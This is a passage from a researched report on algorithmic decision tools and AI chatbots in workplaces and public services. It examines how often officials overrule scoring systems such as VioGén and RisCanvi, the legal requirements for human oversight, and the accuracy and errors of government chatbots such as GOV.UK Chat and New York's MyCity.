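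Mayer and colleagues trace these differences to whether clients thought staff had special expertise and whether staff learned what clients needed through regular contact. Their cases involve predictive software, and they point out that clients could ask a language model for an explanation themselves, which could change their relationship with staff. For example, a customer who could question the bank's assistant that evening might not believe a loan consultant's story about inflation for long.

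### Who can change the tool

Developers altered the software's report to suit the recruiters, an advantage the loan consultants lacked. CU Boulder's article *The rise of the bot boss* describes a larger example. In a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Jason Thatcher, Nadine Kathrin Ostern and three colleagues examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. At that time, it caught about 70% of vandalism. It acted without human approval, so a volunteer could find that it had undone her work.

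The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders from the bot's approval process. Contributors could not challenge the bot directly, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee could raise those complaints with the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules and limited its authority, and contributors gained formal ways to challenge its decisions. The bot could still remove edits, but within limits that contributors had helped to set. Error rates fell over time.

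Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who argue in public and can stop contributing whenever they like, so their objections may carry more weight than an employee's. By contrast, Fox School of Business' *From worker empowerment to managerial control* describes a Chinese company, studied by Detmar Straub and colleagues, that introduced AI to support its salespeople but whose leaders gradually turned it to monitoring and replacing them. The researchers recommend involving workers in the design of such tools and adopting safeguards against misuse by managers. The case shows why staff might be wary of a helpful assistant, since records of how they use it could later be used to assess them.

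### Conditions that recur

Professional standing helps people resist a system only if whoever controls the work respects them. Judges can ignore a score because few people can make them use it. Loan consultants had the respect of their customers, and seed sorters had the respect of supply chain managers, but neither group could stop its employer from handing decisions to a machine. Their standing did affect how they presented those decisions afterwards.

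Being able to check an AI's output can make staff more willing to use it. The lung radiologists examined outputs closely and made more use of the AI than colleagues who did not. Checking gave them grounds to accept suggestions they would otherwise have had to take on trust. Where staff cannot check, the outcome seems to depend on whether they are free to refuse. The breast radiologists were free to refuse and dismissed most of the marks, while the loan consultants had to pass on decisions they thought were wrong.

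Who chose a tool doesn't reliably predict whether staff will follow it. Managers chose the tool both in the newsrooms, where some writers ignored it, and at the recruiters' firm, where staff promoted it. The bone-age radiologists were enthusiastic about their software and joined a study of it, but did not work its results into their judgement. Whether staff can change a tool after it arrives may matter more, as it did for the recruiters and Wikipedia's editors.

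People also consider what they would gain or lose by following the system. The recruiters gained an argument that senior managers would listen to, while the loan consultants risked becoming unnecessary. Neither group's reaction depended much on how accurate the software was.

These conditions are plausible, but there are too few studies to test them against each other. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and a comparison of three workplaces covers at most three of them. Mayer and colleagues also identified their two conditions after seeing how the three cases turned out, as is normal in this kind of research, so their explanation still needs to be tested on other workplaces. Such studies also cannot show how common any of these outcomes is. An employer with many similar offices could learn more by giving all of them the same assistant and choosing at random which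 ones get extra time to check its work, or a say in changing it.

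## Does the right to overrule keep public officials in charge?

Officials who use scoring software in job centres, prisons and police stations can usually overrule it, unlike the loan consultants who had to present an AI tool's decisions to customers. Governments often cite this power when someone objects to the software. Whether it keeps officials in charge depends on whether they use it in the right cases and on how much of the decision other people made before the case reached them.

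### Discretion and who holds it

*Discretion* is an official's freedom to judge a case on its own facts. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other frontline staff in effect make public policy. The rules they apply are often vague or contradictory, and their superiors cannot watch every encounter. They also have too many clients, so they invent shortcuts, such as giving most of their effort to the people most likely to succeed. Discretion can therefore hurt clients as well as help them. For example, an official who bends a rule for one struggling parent can treat another more harshly because she dislikes him.

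*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this discretion changed as Dutch agencies computerised student grants and traffic fines. At first, an official decided each case from a paper file. In what the paper calls a *screen-level* bureaucracy, the official enters the details into software that guides or limits the decision. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff maintain it, answer questions from the public or deal with objections.

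Discretion in a system-level agency belongs mostly to the people who turn the law into code. If a statute gives less money to students who live "at home", for example, a designer has to decide whether that includes a student who goes home every weekend. The designer's answer applies to every student in the country, so a mistake affects far more people than one caseworker's would.

Something similar happened in Poland, where job centres began using a program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Mazur compared the program with the law behind it and found discrepancies that went far beyond what was needed to adapt a legal text for a computer and pointed to political decisions. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) mentions discrepancies in the range of data the program processed and in the rules for changing a person's profile. The clerks' power to overrule the program therefore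 depended partly on how its developers had built it.

The power to overrule also came late in the process. Clerks first had to record a jobseeker's main obstacle to finding work by choosing one of 22 predefined answers. They could reject the resulting profile, but they could not add an answer or create a fourth profile.

### How often officials overrule

The Polish program used 24 pieces of information about each person to assign a profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Around 30% were put in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as addiction or chronic illness, and in practice they got little help. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics suggested that they changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mainly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble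 with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

In many offices, the computer's profile determined the outcome. In others, it was one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to what the jobseeker wanted. A clerk who did this by choosing different answers during the interview never had to overrule the program, so the statistics would count her as agreeing with it.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Police ask her a series of questions, and the resulting score helps determine what protection she gets, such as regular patrols or a place in a shelter. Officers accepted the score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the same figure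 from a 2014 study, though The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that the audit relied on limited data. Officials gave the figure again in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), so either the rate has hardly changed in ten years or people are still repeating an old number.

Eticas also writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from saying that officers accepted 95% of scores. If every officer handled 20 cases and changed one score, officers would have accepted 95% of scores, but every officer would have overruled the software once.

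According to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), officers may raise a score but not lower it, and must justify any increase in an additional report. An officer who thinks a score is too high therefore cannot record her disagreement, and is included in the 95% along with colleagues who agree with the score.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether an inmate will reoffend. It informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with it are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that, according to the head of the rehabilitation service, the validators' level matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of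 cases.

Since 2016, software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has given a risk score to calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Call screeners decide whether the county should investigate, but for the highest scores the default is to investigate unless a supervisor overrides it. The Associated Press (2022) reported in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

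| System | Who can depart from it | How often they do | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-centre profiles, Poland | Clerks | Just under 1% | Early statistics reported by AlgorithmWatch |
| VioGén, Spain | Police officers, upwards only | About 5% | A 2014 study, and officials in 2024 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Validators | 5% or less | One official's estimate, given to AlgorithmWatch |
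| Child-welfare screening, Allegheny County | Call screeners, or supervisors for the highest scores | About 33% | Researchers' analysis of county data |

The last figure counts decisions that did not match the score, a broader category than formal overrides, so the gap between Allegheny and the others is probably smaller than it looks.

### Deference or agreement

A low override rate may mean that officers defer to the software or that they agree with it. The rate is the share of cases an officer would decide differently on her own, multiplied by the share of those cases in which she overrides the software. If she would decide 5% of cases differently and overrides the software in all of them, the rate is 5%, and the software has changed none of her decisions. If she would decide half of all cases differently and overrides the software in a tenth of them, the rate is also 5%, but the software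 has changed 45% of her decisions.

RisCanvi could fit either description. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient, so frequent agreement is not suspicious in itself. But an independent audit in 2024, reported by Martínez Cristóbal, found that even the full version missed 72% of violent reoffenders. Validators who accept 95% of its results presumably let most of those misses through, though they might have missed the same people without the tool.

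VioGén's failures are just as hard to interpret. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had scored as negligible or low risk. But about 85% of women in active cases had low scores in late 2024. If the share was similar when the victims died, the 15% with higher scores accounted for 44% of the deaths, so higher scores did indicate greater risk. Nobody knows how many of those 55 women an officer would have judged to be in danger without a score.

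A technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers test whether staff were deferring to risk scores or agreeing with them. For a time, the software showed screeners some scores that misstated the risk. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, which evidently affected their decisions.

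A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared four years of decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. Staff reduced the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% to 9%. This shows that a right to overrule can make a large difference where staff use it. However, a smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear-cut.

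### Does advice carry more weight because it comes from an algorithm?

Officials might defer to software because they think machines know best, or because they would defer to any expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tried to distinguish these explanations in three Dutch experiments. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a human resources officer's written evaluation and a score out of 10 that predicted her future performance, which they were told was 95% accurate. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had.

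The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who followed the score had to dismiss a teacher with a good or mixed review.

| Participants | Followed the score from an algorithm | Followed the score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments, participants followed the algorithm and human experts at similar rates, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed human experts. Most people in every group ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

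The second and third experiments also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, and for others a Dutch one. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent followed the score against El Amrani in 12.3% of cases and against the Dutch-named teacher in 8.6%. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak, because it is significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042, or 0.083 on a two-sided one). The gap did not differ significantly by the source of the advice, though in the raw figures it was wider for human experts.

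The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who followed the score against El Amrani in 5.0% of cases and against the Dutch-named teacher in 8.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Many participants brought up the scandal themselves. It probably made them more alert to discrimination, although the sample also differed from the earlier ones.

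The experiments in this paper suggest that the word "algorithm" adds little weight to advice. People sometimes cite the paper as if it had shown that officials over-trust machines. Martínez Cristóbal, for example, cites it when describing how people accept automated suggestions unconditionally, which these participants did not do. The experiments do not show that officials resist software at work either. The participants had only three teachers to compare, saw all the evidence on one screen, and could reject the score without writing a justification or answering to a supervisor. At work, deadlines, defaults and the fear of blame may still add a great deal of weight to automated advice, as the Kentucky bail study implies.

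Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials about how they use such tools. Most often, the officials combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Snow calls this *artificing*, a play on *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's word for settling for a decision that is good enough. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. The officials' approach seemed to depend on how well they understood the tool, how highly they regarded human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they could modify it, and whether its results matched their expectations. Interviews probably understate deference, because few professionals would say that they just follow the computer.

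### Benefits advisers with a chatbot

These scores and profiles mostly predate chat assistants. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant gives frontline workers right and wrong answers. The 125 participants were caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for public benefits but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The questions covered points that government staff often get wrong.

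A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written these suggestions into the test in advance, so they could make the chatbot anything from 53% to 100% accurate. They then compared performance on the 35 questions for which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Correct without a chatbot | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong |
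|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which caseworkers would usually have answered correctly on their own. These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help. If it is right with probability *r*, a caseworker can expect to answer 73*r* + 18.5(1 − *r*) per cent of the questions correctly. When *r* is above about 0.36, this is more than the 38 per cent she would answer correctly alone. For the easy questions, the threshold is 0.81, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only four such questions.

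The chatbot that prompted the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On open-ended versions of 89 of those questions, which are closer to what clients ask, it was right 76% of the time. It could therefore help caseworkers overall while making them worse at the questions they already knew how to answer.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate answered 76% of the full test correctly, compared with 73% for those whose chatbot was 80–93% accurate. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good chatbots and bad ones. They could not tell which suggestions to reject, though an employer who saw them reject nearly a third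 might think they were supervising the chatbot closely.

Even the least accurate versions of the chatbot, with 53–73% accuracy, still raised average scores on the full test from 49% to 57%. Checking answers was also harder in the test than it would be at work, because Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, while the chatbot Nava describes cites its sources. But work is harder in other ways, because caseworkers have to write their own questions and deal with interruptions.

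Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of the same chatbot, reports an average improvement of 40%. That appears to be a relative figure, since the average score rose by 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

### Two scandals in which challenge failed

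The Australian government's Robodebt scheme claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. From 2015 the scheme divided the annual figure into 26 equal parts and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps by finding payslips several years old.

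People did challenge the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. From 2017, tribunal members set aside debts in individual cases. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the government kept using it for everyone else. It did not concede in court until November 2019. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

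Robodebt's software did simple arithmetic very fast. A clerk with a calculator who followed the same instructions would have produced the same unlawful debts, though far fewer of them. Ministers and senior officials chose the method, moved the burden of proof to the public, and removed much of the checking staff had done. Australia's Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy at the time, now promises that a human checks all AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. A check like that would not have stopped Robodebt, because the software correctly applied an unlawful method.

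In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, staff did review individual cases. An algorithm flagged applications, and tax employees examined them by hand and could ask for more information. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount that the data protection authority found both the automated selection and the officials' investigations discriminatory. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that staff received no information about why the system had given an application a high score, so they had little basis for checking the score.

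Much of the damage came from a policy unrelated to the algorithm. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for even a small part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed generally lost. Fraud investigators had also targeted some groups of families without using the algorithm. A fair selection program would have changed which families were investigated, but those selected would still have faced the same ruinous demands.

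### Can oversight make a bad tool look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that such policies can do harm. The policies allow an agency to use a risky tool on condition that a person can correct it, but research gives little reason to think that people can do this reliably. The condition then makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the frontline worker who failed to catch a mistake.

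Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification. For VioGén, this would mean testing whether officers can spot scores that are too low, because the right to raise a score does not show that they can.

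The Allegheny studies are the best evidence against Green's pessimism, since staff there departed from bad scores more often than from good ones. He could reply that the county learned this only after it had started using the system. Another objection is that officials also make mistakes without software. The Los Angeles caseworkers were poor at catching the chatbot's errors, yet scored higher with it than without it. A rule that demanded good oversight before allowing any tool would have denied them that help. Green's approach could meet this objection if it required agencies to test how well staff and software perform together, rather than how many errors staff catch.

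Human oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity or take responsibility. A claimant may want someone to hear her out even if that makes a correct decision no more likely. This is a good reason to keep an official involved, but it does not justify a government in citing the official as proof that its software is safe.

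Martínez Cristóbal goes further than Green and wants some public decisions to remain with people, a principle Spanish lawyers call a *reserva de humanidad* (reserve of humanity). He thinks fear of blame keeps officials from overruling software, and concludes that the oversight required by the EU's AI Act does not work in practice. His evidence is about how staff use VioGén and RisCanvi now, before the relevant part of the Act applies to either.

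### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

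The word "solely" seemed to let an agency easily avoid the article by having an official sign every decision. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that the article had "a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose results officials consider but don't have to follow.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

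The SCHUFA ruling makes it legally important how an organisation uses a system's output. In that case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time, so how often an organisation overrides scores could become evidence of how strongly it draws on them. However, the court set no threshold, and staff may accept most scores partly because they agree with them. Poland's job-centre profiles, which clerks changed in under 1% of cases, would have been an obvious place to apply this reasoning, but the government scrapped them in 2019 after a ruling by the country's constitutional court. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle the legal position of VioGén or RisCanvi, because a separate EU directive covers personal data in policing and the enforcement of sentences.

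Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

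These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare, policing and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

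Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection on its own, because warnings did little to help people who wrote with a biased assistant. An agency could test its own staff by planting wrong answers among the right ones, as the Los Angeles study did, and measuring how they respond.

The Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and officials wrote the rule Robodebt used, which was to divide a year's income by 26.

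## How do public-service chatbots gain authority over the people who use them?

Members of the public usually ask a government chatbot because they do not know the rules, so they have little to check its answer against, whereas a caseworker knows something about the rules and can ask a colleague. The answer is also given in the name of the state that will later decide their claims or collect their taxes. Getting a second opinion may mean waiting on a helpline or reading the long guidance pages that the chatbot was supposed to spare them.

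A public-service chatbot may have no formal authority. Britain's main example is GOV.UK Chat. Its official record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, states under the heading for appeals that "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool". That is true of officials' decisions, but the chatbot can assist decisions that users make.

Suppose a pensioner asks a chatbot about Pension Credit, a top-up for older people on low incomes, and it wrongly suggests that her income is too high. She never applies, so she has no decision to challenge, as she would if an official had refused her, and no official knows she has lost anything. If she discovers the mistake a year later and applies, the government will backdate her claim by up to three months, so she loses at least nine months of payments.

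### GOV.UK Chat and its 90% accuracy

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, released it quietly in the government's smartphone app in March 2026 and launched it officially in May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users.

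GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models but takes its content from about 80,000 pages of official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it produces answers. Software first splits the pages into sections. A language model classifies each message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a factual query. For a factual query, a search finds the sections closest to it in meaning, and the model writes an answer from them. A check then blocks answers that break the service's rules. Errors can therefore arise when the search misses the right page, the model misrepresents its content, or the guidance is incomplete.

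The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy was 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test. Experts and automated tools marked the answers, and counted one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question. This is a demanding test, but an answer that leaves out a condition can mislead someone as badly as a false statement.

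The chatbot also gave no answer to 12% of the questions it was supposed to cover. If the 90% refers only to the answers it gave, about 79 of every 100 such questions got a fully accurate answer, 9 got a faulty one and 12 got none.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The published pilot findings do not support this, because they compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants, not call-centre staff.

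Independent tests since the launch have been small. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who cannot afford a tax adviser, tested the chatbot on a range of common tax questions in May. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) praises some answers but puts accuracy on these questions below 90%. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would be due, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. If the house was a second home that had gained £100,000 in value, the giver could owe about £23,000, with no sale proceeds to pay it from.

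Which?, the consumer organisation, got a good answer from the chatbot about new rules on digital tax records. Its answer to a landlord was correct but left out important conditions. It refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the tester reworded the question.

### Information, advice and the crown logo

The government says GOV.UK Chat provides information, not advice. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025) makes users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers. DSIT's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "clear and reliable answers" that remove the need to call a helpline. One of its sample questions is "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" People who ask this want to know about their own case, and will probably read the reply as advice.

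Some early users of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of errors despite warnings, because they associated GOV.UK with a duty of care, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that some thought the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others expected to spot any mistake themselves. The crown logo also made the tool seem trustworthy.

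The designers then added messages explaining that AI can present false information confidently. After that, just under 80% of research participants understood that an answer might be inaccurate. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes a warning that takes up one of the app's three introductory screens. Every answer also links to its sources, but, as with the summary of the tenant's file, links do little to help users notice what has been left out.

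### The childcare answer

Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot several questions for The Times. One was whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his right to Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme in which the government adds £2 to every £8 a parent pays towards childcare. LBC reports that the chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

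The official rule does set an income limit. A parent is not eligible if she or her partner expects an "adjusted net income" (taxable income minus certain items, such as pension contributions) of over £100,000 in the tax year. The rise would take Neidle to exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit, so the chatbot gave the right result for the wrong reason. That result holds only if he has no other taxable income, since even a few pounds of bank interest would put him over.

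The false reason matters more than the result, because a user can apply it to other cases. Suppose a mother in England earns £99,000 and receives the maximum top-up of £2,000 a year for each of her two children in nursery. She reads the answer, concludes that income makes no difference, and accepts a £2,000 pay rise. She keeps about £960 of it after income tax and national insurance. But her income is now £101,000, so in a full year she loses £4,000 in top-ups and is about £3,040 worse off. She could also lose funded nursery hours, which have the same income limit.

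If she had known about the limit, she could have paid £1,000 of the rise into her pension and remained eligible. She may find out soon, because parents must reconfirm their eligibility every three months. The answer that misled her would have passed a test that checked only whether the chatbot's conclusion was correct.

### Simplexity

The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky coined the term *simplexity* for official guidance that presents complex law as if it were simple. In *Simplexity* (2017), they found that the US tax authority, the IRS, stated disputed points of law as settled rules in its leaflets and booklets, added its own interpretations, and left out exceptions. Some of these departures from the law favoured taxpayers and others favoured the government.

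*Automated Legal Guidance* (2021) applies the idea of simplexity to the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, a program that asks taxpayers questions and gives an answer. It argues that simplexity is more powerful there than in a booklet because the answer is personal, immediate and free of qualifications. Readers of a booklet can at least see that exceptions exist, even if they skip them.

One of LITRG's tests shows how this can happen with a language model. The tester wrote that her pension was £33,000 and asked whether she had to give back her winter fuel payment, which the government recovers from pensioners with incomes above £35,000. The answer began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" and only later suggested checking whether her income was over the threshold. The threshold applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner with the same pension and £5,000 in rent would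 have to repay, but she might well stop reading before she reached that suggestion.

Officials simplify the law when they write guidance, and chatbots that work from that guidance simplify it again. GOV.UK Chat's 90% score measures only the second step, because the assessors compared its answers with GOV.UK content. A chatbot that accurately repeated an oversimplified page would score full marks.

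The user generally bears the loss when guidance departs from the law. If it overstates her tax bill or wrongly suggests that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may overpay or never claim, and nobody is likely to correct her. If it understates her bill, the tax authority can still collect the difference, perhaps with interest and a penalty. Blank and Osofsky add that wealthier people can pay an adviser to find out what the law allows, so the losses fall more heavily on those who depend on free guidance. They accept that simple guidance is useful, since few people could pay their taxes correctly if the IRS gave them only the statute.

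### New York's MyCity chatbot

Wrong answers can also harm people who never used the chatbot. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024 two news outlets, The Markup and The City, reported that it was telling them they could do things that were illegal in New York. It said landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash.

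The chatbot's page carried a warning that answers might be wrong. The warning may persuade a careful landlord to check, but if a landlord relies on a wrong answer and turns a tenant away, it doesn't help the tenant, who never saw it. A landlord has no reason to check an answer that suits him, and he could point to the city's own website if the tenant complained. Nobody has established how many people acted on these answers.

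The city kept the chatbot online, and the mayor, Eric Adams, defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it, citing its cost and poor performance. The chatbot had stayed online for nearly two years after its errors became public, although it had no power over anyone and the city could have switched it off at any time.

### What people would use instead

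Britain's case for an official chatbot rests partly on how badly the existing channels work. Some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and DSIT cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. People also miss out on help because they do not know it exists. More than 100,000 eligible families in England do not take up their funded childcare hours, according to MadeForMums' *New GOV.UK AI tool launches to help parents check childcare funding*. A chatbot that accepts questions in ordinary words at any hour could reach some of them.

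Evidence of the benefit is still limited. In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the Government Digital Service lists only 45 survey responses. Its official record describes the chatbot as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and about as good as using the site's search box. Users need a smartphone, and they also need English because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. Big Issue warns that the service may fail to reach those who need guidance most.

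Many people would otherwise ask a general chatbot. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 general AI models answer questions about British public services. Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and several American institutions used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages, imitating the style of real questions on forums such as Reddit. Seven models each answered 7,355 of these questions, and four OpenAI models each answered 500.

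Another AI model split each response into claims and compared them with the reference answer. The score combines the share of claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference that the response covers. A response with 20 claims, ten of which match all ten facts in the reference, scores 0.67 because it covers the whole reference but only half its claims are supported. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Medians were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. The Open Data Institute notes that one model's response included the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order.

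The models declined to answer in only 0% to 1.37% of cases when they had no sample answers to imitate. Most of these rates are too low to distinguish from errors by the software that detected refusals, which wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. Low refusal rates are partly to be expected, because every question had an answer on GOV.UK and the researchers did not count responses with disclaimers as refusals. But the models also gave wrong answers, so users could not assume an answer was correct just because the model had not refused.

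These results do not measure GOV.UK Chat, which looks up official pages before it answers. The scoring also penalised true statements that were missing from the reference, and several of the models were small or old. Still, the study suggests why a government might want its own service. GOV.UK Chat left 12% of relevant questions unanswered, which frustrates users but may protect some from a bad guess. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that HMRC, the British tax authority, has already found AI summaries repeating a false VAT deadline that began on one website.

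### Who gets to speak to a person

Someone whose problem does not fit the guidance needs, above all, to still be able to reach an official. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has sought a supplier for an AI system to answer benefit calls. Callers would describe their problem in their own words, and the system would work out what they wanted and route them. The contract is worth up to £23.4 million and could run from July 2026 to 2032, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*.

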